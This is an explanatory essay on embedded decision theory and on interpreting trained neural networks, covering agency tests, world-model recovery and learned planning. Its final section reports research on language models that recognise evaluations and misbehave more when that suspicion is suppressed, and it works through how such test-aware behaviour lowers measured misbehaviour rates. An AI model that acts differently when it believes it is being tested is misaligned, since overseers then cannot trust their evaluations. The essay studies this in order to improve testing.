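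Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that learns the consequences of its actions by occasionally acting at random, at moments it can't predict. Such an agent would soon discover that the $10 note is worth $10, but its experience could mislead it when a surprising action has different consequences from a habitual one. In their example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or treats it as a freak event. If the agent concluded from this that stealing is profitable and began to steal on purpose, it would not get the job.

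### May a deliberator predict its own choice?

Philosophers have debated a similar restriction for people. Isaac Levi argued that someone who is still deliberating cannot coherently assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. One argument for this view is that bets can't measure those probabilities. If she thinks it 90% likely that she will take the $10, she should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she does. But holding the ticket gives her another reason to take the $10, so the price doesn't measure what she believed before she bought it. James Joyce and Alan Hájek have defended such probabilities against Levi. One reply to the betting argument is that a belief can exist even if bets are a bad way to measure it.

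Some decision theories need probabilities for your own acts. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* recounts a problem called Death in Damascus. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow, in the city listed in a book written in advance, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Fleeing looks better the more likely you are to stay, because the book is then more likely to list Damascus, and staying looks better the more likely you are to flee. Without probabilities for your acts, the theory couldn't describe this instability.

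Part of the dispute is easy to settle for programs, because a program can store a probability for its own output while it is still searching, and an engineer can read that number in its memory. Whether the program should use the number is a separate question. A's conclusion that it will take the $5, for example, is accurate but costs A $5.

### An agent-shaped hole

An engineer has no trouble with the five-and-ten problem. She replaces A with the one-line program "return 5", and U returns 5. If she uses "return 10" instead, U returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that this is easy because, by considering different agents for the same problem, she has already divided the world into an agent and the rest of the world, where any of those agents could be placed. The agent can't find this division by observation. It belongs to a world in which it takes one action, and it can't see the function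 that relates each possible action to a result.

Demski and Garrabrant don't accept that this makes the puzzle an illusion. Even if agents invent their counterfactuals, something people do when deciding reliably gets them the $10. A woman who knows that she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5 unless she were blind, but she still concludes that the $5 would leave her worse off. Nobody has yet written down a general procedure that copies this success without also allowing A's failure. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect knowing their own actions to trouble future machines. They use the case because it exposes a gap in the theory of choice even where the agent knows everything and only has to pick the larger sum.

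Unlike undecidability or a self-defeating forecast, this obstacle arises because the program chooses. A payroll program never has to compute what would happen if it printed a payslip that it won't print. But the engineer still understands A completely. She can predict that it takes the $5, prove it and explain why, though she may lack a general recipe for writing a better agent.

For this particular problem, the programmer can also give the program the boundary it lacks between itself and its environment. She could write U as a function with an empty slot and have A run it with 5 and with 10. Demski agrees in the comments that an agent that already has such a boundary can think about the environment alone and take the $10.

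It is harder to say where the slot should go when the agent appears in the world more than once. A commenter called Gurkenglas suggested that the agent should always leave itself an infinitesimal chance of taking the other note, so that no proof about its own choice would count as certain. Garrabrant replied with an example of twins who have the same code, face the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the $10. Since the twins act alike, the agent can prove that its expected payoff is 5(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 5 + 5*p*. But by a spurious argument it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes its expected payoff 5 − 5*p*. If the agent takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, so does the twin, and the spurious argument succeeds. Gurkenglas answered that the twin would have the same infinitesimal uncertainty.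 Garrabrant's point was that the suggestion depends on somebody separating the agent from its environment by hand, and that they might do so in the wrong place.

When the engineer replaces the agent's decision with a constant, she can also leave out effects of the computation behind it. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that may overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. Replacing its decision removes that computation and the heat it produces.

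### Does the program just need a better analyser?

A commenter called Shmi thought that the five-and-ten problem had little to do with decision theory. In Shmi's view, someone who knows what she will do has no reason to ask what would happen if she did something else, because anybody who acted differently would be a different person. An agent choosing between the $5 and the $10 should examine its own algorithm, find that it leads to the $10 and stop there. Shmi said that accepting this means giving up the delusion of making conscious decisions.

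Vladimir Nesov asked why an agent would examine its own algorithm if it couldn't use the result. The agent might find that its algorithm leads to the $10 and then take the $5. Shmi found this unintelligible, since nothing can act contrary to its own algorithm. If the examination gives the wrong answer, Shmi argued, the agent needs a better algorithm analyser, and it shouldn't matter whether the algorithm is the agent's own or somebody else's. Nesov replied that one can easily write an algorithm with any rule at all for turning predictions into decisions. If the rule is to do the opposite of what is predicted, the agent will never get a correct prediction. The programmer must still specify a response to each possible prediction, even though all but one of them will never be used.

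What divides them is whether the algorithm's output is settled independently of the analysis. Shmi assumes that it is, as it would be for an outside observer whose subject never sees her results. Nesov is discussing an algorithm that runs the analysis as one of its own steps. With two notes, there are only four rules for turning the analyser's answer into a choice:

| Rule | Answers that would be correct |
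|---|---|
| Take the $5 whatever the answer | "$5" |
| Take the $10 whatever the answer | "$10" |
| Take the note named in the answer | "$5" and "$10" |
| Take the other note | none |

Under the first two rules, Shmi is right that a better analyser corrects every mistake, but the analysis then plays no part in the decision, as Nesov objected. Under the last rule, no analyser can help. Shmi's proposal, to see where the algorithm leads and stop there, sounds most like the third rule. Under that rule, an analyser can correctly answer "$5" and still leave the agent with the smaller note. For example, if the agent looks for a proof that it will take the $5, and takes it on finding one, it gets the $5, just as the payroll program prints "done". If it looks for a proof about the $10 instead, it gets the $10.

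Shmi's claim holds for an outsider. If she has the rule and the analyser's code, she can treat them together as one ordinary algorithm, and it doesn't matter to her whose it is. Nesov's claim is about what to write in the code. To choose well, an agent needs a way to compare the notes, which even a perfect prediction of its own choice doesn't provide.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

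Perhaps the agent should reason directly from a counterlogical, a supposition that contradicts logic, such as that its code returns a different output on the same input. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory takes this approach, telling an agent to ask what would happen if its decision algorithm, regarded as a mathematical function, had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to answer this question.

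Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he finds this worrying. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction and accept whatever follows, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If A in fact returns 5, then "if A returned 10, U would return 10" holds, but so does "if A returned 10, U would return a round square". Schwarz also asks whether a function that had a different output for one problem would keep its actual outputs for all the others. If not, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

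Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks the problem is rarer than it looks and partly solvable. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm I would be using in the imagined situation. "If my decision algorithm recommended the $5" is then an ordinary supposition, since I might have used a different algorithm. The supposition becomes impossible only if I am certain that I use one particular function and would keep using it whatever it returned. Few people are certain of this, but a program that can read its own source code might be.

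For these cases, Kocurek suggests treating the supposition as a change in what words mean. For example, we can see that "if 1 were prime, there would be five primes below 10" is right by reading "prime" in a way that includes 1 and counting 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. We don't have to imagine a world with different arithmetic. Similarly, to evaluate "if A returned 10", we let the name "A" stand for a function that returns 10 and work out what U returns. This avoids round squares, because the altered reading contains no contradiction. Kocurek also answers Schwarz's technical worry that probabilities under an impossible supposition might break the laws of probability. They need not, if we distinguish the agent's own use of words such as "not" from the theorist's.

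Kocurek grants that this isn't a complete theory, because it doesn't settle which new readings are reasonable. In the twin problem, one reading changes what "A" stands for for both the agent and its twin, and another changes it only for the agent. Only the first gives the twin the same choice as the agent, so someone still has to decide which parts of the problem count as the agent.

### Supposing that one is a different program

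Schwarz suggests another supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in the present problem". It involves no contradiction, because such agents could exist. Jessica Taylor, who has written on decision theory for AI, proposed a similar idea called "policy-dependent source code". A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible series of observations. A robot might read its own code, turn left, and later wonder what would have happened if it had turned right. On Taylor's proposal, its code would have been different, so it would have read different code. The past would also have been different, since the programmers must have written that other code.

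Demski objected that worlds in which the programmers wrote something else may differ from ours in irrelevant ways. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. To evaluate the right path, it considers worlds in which somebody built a robot that turns right despite this experience, and those worlds may be strange. If a tenth of them pay $200 for turning right and the rest pay $5, the average is $24.50, so the robot turns right. But in the actual world it gets $5. Taylor answered that it was still more natural to imagine a robot that doesn't maximise its payoff than to imagine that the same maximising code turned right. Even if so, the strange worlds still distort the estimate, as damaged circuits did in Soares and Fallenstein's example. Taylor later wrote that the idea works less well than it had seemed at first. Schwarz's version also needs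 a safeguard against irrelevant differences, because the kind of agent who takes the other note may differ from the actual agent in other respects.

Before turning to source code, Taylor favoured counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The agent is just uncertain about its choice beforehand, and while it is uncertain it can use ordinary "if" sentences about each action. This view is simple, but it makes the alternatives depend on what somebody knows, which is what annoyed Gordon Seidoh Worley. An observer who has already computed the choice can't use the same sentences to judge whether it was a good one, because every "if" sentence about the action not taken is now trivially true. Spurious proofs also return if the agent becomes certain too early.

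Chris Leong suggests separating two tasks that decision theorists often run together. On the embedded view, the agent uses a decision theory to evaluate its options, and its use of that theory is itself part of the world it is reasoning about. On the external view, someone outside the problem compares different agents, which don't have to use the evaluator's own method. The distinction is useful in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box contains $1,000. If an agent's code always takes only the closed box, there is no consistent answer to how much that agent would have got by taking both. But with a perfect predictor, an external judge can truthfully say that this agent gets $1 million and that a different agent, which takes both boxes, gets $1,000. The judge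 avoids the contradiction, but this leaves open how an agent inside the problem could make the same comparison.

### Choosing a policy from outside

In June 2026, Beren Millidge proposed reducing decision theory to the external comparison. The environment is a program, Env, that takes a policy and returns a payoff, and the best policy is the one that maximizes Env(Policy). According to Millidge, functional decision theory then looks like the most obvious theory and doesn't need counterlogicals.

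One of Millidge's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical twin. The agent gets 10 if both players cooperate, −5 if both defect, −20 if only the agent cooperates, and 20 if only the agent defects. Since the twin runs the same policy, the environment calls that policy twice, once for each player. Here both calls must return the same move, so the payoffs of 20 and −20 never come up. The environment returns 10 for the policy "cooperate" and −5 for "defect", so the search picks cooperation.

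The method also solves the five-and-ten problem. U returns 5 for the policy "return 5" and 10 for the policy "return 10", so the search picks the second. The search never evaluates what a particular program would get by returning something it doesn't return.

Millidge uses the same framework to explain why causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The theory in effect assumes that the environment contains an extra line of code, which overwrites the agent's choice after the predictor has run the policy. If that line existed, taking both boxes would be right, because doing so would add $1,000 without affecting the prediction. Whether it exists is a question about the environment, so Millidge regards the paradox as a disagreement about the situation rather than about rational choice.

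But a programmer who writes Env with a slot for the policy has already chosen which parts of the situation depend on the agent's policy. In the twin problem, she has used that policy for both the agent and the twin. Suppose she instead describes the same situation by calling the policy only for the agent and writing out the twin's code in full. If that code cooperates, the policy "cooperate" brings 10 and "defect" brings 20. If it defects, they bring −20 and −5. The search picks defection in both cases. If the twin is running the same search on the same description, it defects too, and each gets −5 instead of the 10 they would get if both cooperated. Every physical part of the situation behaves the same way in both descriptions, which differ only in whether changing the agent's policy changes the twin's.

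Millidge explicitly leaves aside how an agent would construct its model of the environment, since every decision theory needs one. That is reasonable for comparing decision theories. As an answer to Demski and Garrabrant, however, it assumes the outside view, because they were asking how an agent could arrive at such a model when nobody has marked its place in the world. Taylor had similarly argued that updateless decision theory, which also chooses whole policies, makes sense once somebody has split the problem into policies and their consequences, but runs into difficulties otherwise.

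The agent can't always find all the slots by searching for its own code, because a twin may run different code that computes the same function. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise all such equivalents of a given agent in every description of a world. An engineer looking at an unmarked description from outside faces the same limit. In practice, she usually knows which parts are copies because she put them there, and she can write the slots into the program's model.

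## Does the answer hold for trained neural networks?

An engineer can mark the copies of an agent in a model of the world if she knows which parts of the code are the agent. In a trained neural network, nobody wrote those parts. A network consists of many small units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the results and a further constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training usually begins with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the network's final output improves. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why the arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. The bank clerk who could repeat every loan calculation was in a similar position, but he had forty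 constants instead of billions, and somebody had chosen them for a reason.

### Two planners with the same training record

Suppose a route planner consists of a single neuron that receives the travel times for the motorway and the river road. The planner returns the river road if the neuron's output is above 0, and the motorway otherwise. Weights of 1 and −1 make the neuron subtract the river road's time from the motorway's. If the motorway takes 30 minutes and the river road takes 25, the output is 5, so the planner returns the river road. The planner has compared the two options, although no programmer wrote a comparison.

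Suppose the motorway took 30 minutes on every evening in the training data. Training might then produce a weight of 0 for the motorway, a weight of −1 for the river road and a constant of 30. This neuron subtracts the river time from 30, so it gives the same output as the first neuron on every training example. But on an evening when the motorway takes 20 minutes, the first planner returns the motorway and the second still returns the river road. The second planner reacts to a single number, as the boiler code does.

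An engineer can see the difference at a glance when there are so few constants, but with billions she first has to find out whether the network compares options at all. She can vary the inputs, or change a number halfway through the calculation, and see how the output changes. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because it concerns arbitrary programs, and one pass through a fixed network always ends.

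### When is a thermostat an agent?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether a system is an agent. They disagree even about the boiler code, a very simple thermostat.

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the boiler code "wants" the room at 18 degrees and "believes" it is at 16, we correctly predict that it will switch the boiler on. Dennett holds that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

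In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy grants that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. But he gives reasons for ascribing beliefs to more complex programs even when we have the complete listing. We may be unable to observe the program's current state, a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations establishes a general statement. These reasons also apply to a trained neural network, whose weights are a complete listing that hardly anybody can read.

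The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and Bennett argues that a purely mechanical description would miss what these cases have in common. Talk of goals is useful there because it unifies them. The boiler code fails this test because its single line already covers every case. An engineer can apply the test to a network only if she already knows something about its mechanism, which is what she was trying to find out.

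In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. A device hypothesis specifies how the system responds to each input. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal, and the observer works out which actions would achieve it. The observer starts by giving both types of hypothesis equal probability, then updates on how probable each makes the observed behaviour. In the general version, each extra bit in a description halves the hypothesis's prior probability. If a goal's description is three bits shorter than a rule's, and both fit the behaviour perfectly, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the goal. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because "keep the room near 18 degrees" is about as simple as "if it is below 18, heat".

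They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The numbers below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Observed path | Device | Agent | Better description |
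|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but only because it allows no possibilities other than agent and device, neither of which describes that path well.

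A good score as an agent also doesn't show that a system looks ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without the program's tree search. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. The same would be true of a huge table of good moves, so this test cannot distinguish the look-ahead program from its lookup table.

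Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on actual behaviour may count a rock as an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice that can step left or right to find cheese. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, these probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts stepping left meets this definition of an agent.

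The boiler code fails the test because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if an installer replaced the heater with a cooler. But the designers would have written different code for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains a network by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its weights no longer change.

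That verdict may not hold for networks that receive a description of their situation. A language model's weights are fixed while it answers, but if its instructions mention that two controls have been swapped, it may press the other one. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on how the engineer tells it about the change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection, that the verdict can depend on how the analyst draws the causal diagram, and proposes a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, suggests considering how much sense it makes to treat AI systems as agents instead of arguing about whether they will "be agents".

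### Recovering a world model from choices

An observer can learn more about a system that pursues many goals than about a thermostat. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can set such a system's goals and see its choices can work out how its environment behaves. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

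The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random. Its goals may consist of up to *n* steps to achieve in order, or of alternatives between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *n* is greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

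√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.75, as for the mouse's steps on the ice, and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 when *n* is 101 and about 0.0065 when *n* is 10,001. With long enough goals, the estimate becomes accurate even for an agent that usually fails, provided that its failure rate doesn't rise as the goals get longer.

The proof uses a series of choices that resemble bets. Suppose an ideal mouse must make ten attempts to step right. If it first presses a red button, it succeeds if at most *r* attempts work. If it first presses a blue button, it succeeds if more than *r* work. When *r* is 7, red has a 47% chance of success, so the mouse presses blue. When *r* is 8, red has a 76% chance, so it presses red. An observer who sees only which button the mouse presses can infer that *P* is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and with more attempts she can narrow the range.

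Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an ideal agent of this kind. We can learn equally little from the boiler code, since it accepts no goals and the same line works in both a draughty hut and a well-insulated flat.

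*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, as long as δ is below ½. An agent with δ = ½ could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker than the original, and in the example with *n* = 101 the error bound rises from 0.065 to about 0.11. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise.

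The extended theorem even covers agents that cannot see which state they are in. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and explains that the best strategy for these goals is to place the right bet and then move at random until all the attempts have happened. Moving at random works as well as anything else because there is no time limit. The agent therefore needs the right probabilities for its bet but hardly any ability to navigate.

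An engineer also can't conclude from the theorem that a network plans, because the theorem applies to every agent that meets its conditions, including one that stores a separate answer for every goal. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that any rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

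### Planning inside game-playing networks

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In normal play, the engine combines this network with an ordinary search program, but they examined the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass. They chose puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

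One experiment used activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one position, save some of its intermediate numbers, and insert them into a run on a slightly different position. If the proposed move changes a lot, those numbers mattered. In Leela, the numbers attached to squares where later moves in the best line would end had an unusually large effect. Jenner and colleagues also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a network's intermediate numbers, and it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

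The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. Patching provides evidence that the network does use this information. But neither method shows how the network finds the later moves or whether it compares them with other moves. The chosen puzzles were also ones where look-ahead was especially likely.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several lines of play, which is closer to a search in the full sense. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

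*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, for which the correct move appears partway through the network but is not the final output. It repeats Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override look-ahead that is still working. An engineer who finds a search inside a network therefore can't assume that the search decides the move. In A*, by contrast, the code returns the route that the search finds.

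Research on the puzzle Sokoban gives a more complete picture. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that carries numbers forward from one move to the next. They found that the network represents a plan, and that this representation predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training rewards this behavior.

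Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a similar Sokoban network in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained probes to read the network's internal representations of the direction in which it would push a box from each square. When they altered these representations, the network's behaviour changed to match. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in bidirectional search.

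*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced this process to particular weights. Some groups of numbers, the path channels, represent the direction a box will leave each square. Certain weights extend these paths square by square. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. An engineer can recognise this as backtracking, although no programmer wrote it. The analysis is partial, so it provides nothing like the proof that A* returns a shortest route.

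Language models can plan too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its intermediate numbers already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had at least two candidate words and arranged the line around one of them, but the experiment doesn't show how it ranks the candidates. The researchers traced the computation in a simplified stand-in for the model, and the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

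### How readable are the parts?

All these studies depend on finding parts of a network that mean something. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says researchers first hoped to find one concept per neuron but gave up when single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, called features. But by 2025, different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

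Recent work has revived interest in single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of features from sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for finding combinations of neurons. A description is sparse if only a few of its parts matter for a given computation.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata reconsidered a neuron in an early image-recognition network that had seemed to mix cat faces with the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron responds to both because both contain a V-shaped contour. It also responds to V-shaped flames, and round shapes reduce its output. Cammarata calls the general pattern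 recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and acquires related ones during training. In a language model, for example, a neuron may respond to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The new estimate is that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, so the result depends far more on what counts as one meaning. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

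*I Can See Everything*, a long review of the debate, argues that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because they concern different models and standards. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. But separate work at Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), supports part of Cammarata's case. It found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

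Labelling neurons does not explain the algorithm they carry out. In the small planner, an engineer could label the two inputs "motorway time" and "river time" without knowing whether the neuron subtracts one from the other or ignores the first. The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a similar worry about combinations of neurons. He worries that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The Sokoban research went further than labelling by identifying both what the path channels represent and which weights extend and erase the paths.

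### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can't yet read most of a large model's algorithm, so they rely heavily on behavioural tests. These tests are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. For a randomly chosen test and real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an 83% chance of rating the test as more test-like, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. In an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year, Anthropic found that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests, which suggests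 that the suspicion had influenced the earlier results.

A model's output may not mention everything the model recognises. Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's intermediate numbers into readable text. According to Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish summary of this research, the translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview represented their situation as a test more often than their output indicated.

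For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are tests and in 10% of all other tasks. If it recognises 80 of every 100 tests, the testers observe misbehaviour in 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 of the 100, a rate of 2.8%. But if the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in real use is 10%. Now suppose the model mentions its suspicion in only 40 of the 80 tests it recognises, and the testers discard those 40. Of the remaining 60 tests, the model recognised 40 and missed 20, so they contain 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 cases of misbehaviour. The testers would then estimate a rate of 4%, which is closer to 10% but still much too low.

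None of this requires self-reference. A route planner might work well only when its traffic feed contains fewer than ten cars, as it always does in the laboratory. Its test results would be misleading even though it has no description of itself and no concept of a tester. Doctors face a similar problem with patients whose blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so they send these patients home with a monitor. In both cases, the measurements come from unrepresentative conditions. If a deterministic program received exactly the same input in a test as in real use, it would return the same output, whatever information it contained about itself.

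A network that models its testers is harder to analyse because its behaviour may depend on what it predicts they will look for, so results from one kind of test may not carry over to another. To explain that behaviour, an analyst needs the network's model of the tester, just as she needed minimax's opponent model to explain its moves. Minimax's opponent model was in its code, but nobody wrote down the network's model of the tester, and it may change with the conversation. How the network models the tester is still a fact about the network that she could in principle discover.

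A model can recognise a test without learning what result the tester predicted. But if developers publish their forecasts and these end up in later models' training data, a model can learn a forecast about itself. It then matters whether the forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after the model learns it.

### Opacity and agency

Comparing systems that have only one of these difficulties helps separate the effects of size and opacity from those of modelling oneself or others. The image-recognition network with the V-shaped contours doesn't choose actions or model agents, but researchers misread one of its neurons for years. FairBot reasons about an opponent that reasons about FairBot, and a few lines of logic are enough to prove what it does. The Sokoban network plans dozens of steps ahead, and researchers have traced much of its planning to particular weights. So most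 of the difficulty with trained networks comes from their size and the lack of a human-written algorithm, and it would remain in an equally large network that only labelled pictures.

A network that can recognize tests is harder to understand from outside, but mainly because networks are opaque. If an engineer could tell from the weights when a model classifies an input as a likely test and what it does then, she could correct her test results, as she could for a payroll program with a special mode for auditors.

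Another difficulty does come from treating a system as an agent. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from an agent's choices and goals, while inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, recovers the goals from the choices and a world model. An analyst who knows neither the goals nor the world model may be stuck. Suppose a network switches on a machine in a room at 17 degrees. It may have the goal of warming the room and model the machine as a heater, or have the goal of cooling the room and model the machine as a cooler. Both explanations predict the same action. The analyst can distinguish them by telling the network that the machine is a heater. If the network accepts this, it leaves the machine on under the first explanation and switches it off under the second. If the network treats the message as part of a test, its response may not settle which explanation is right.
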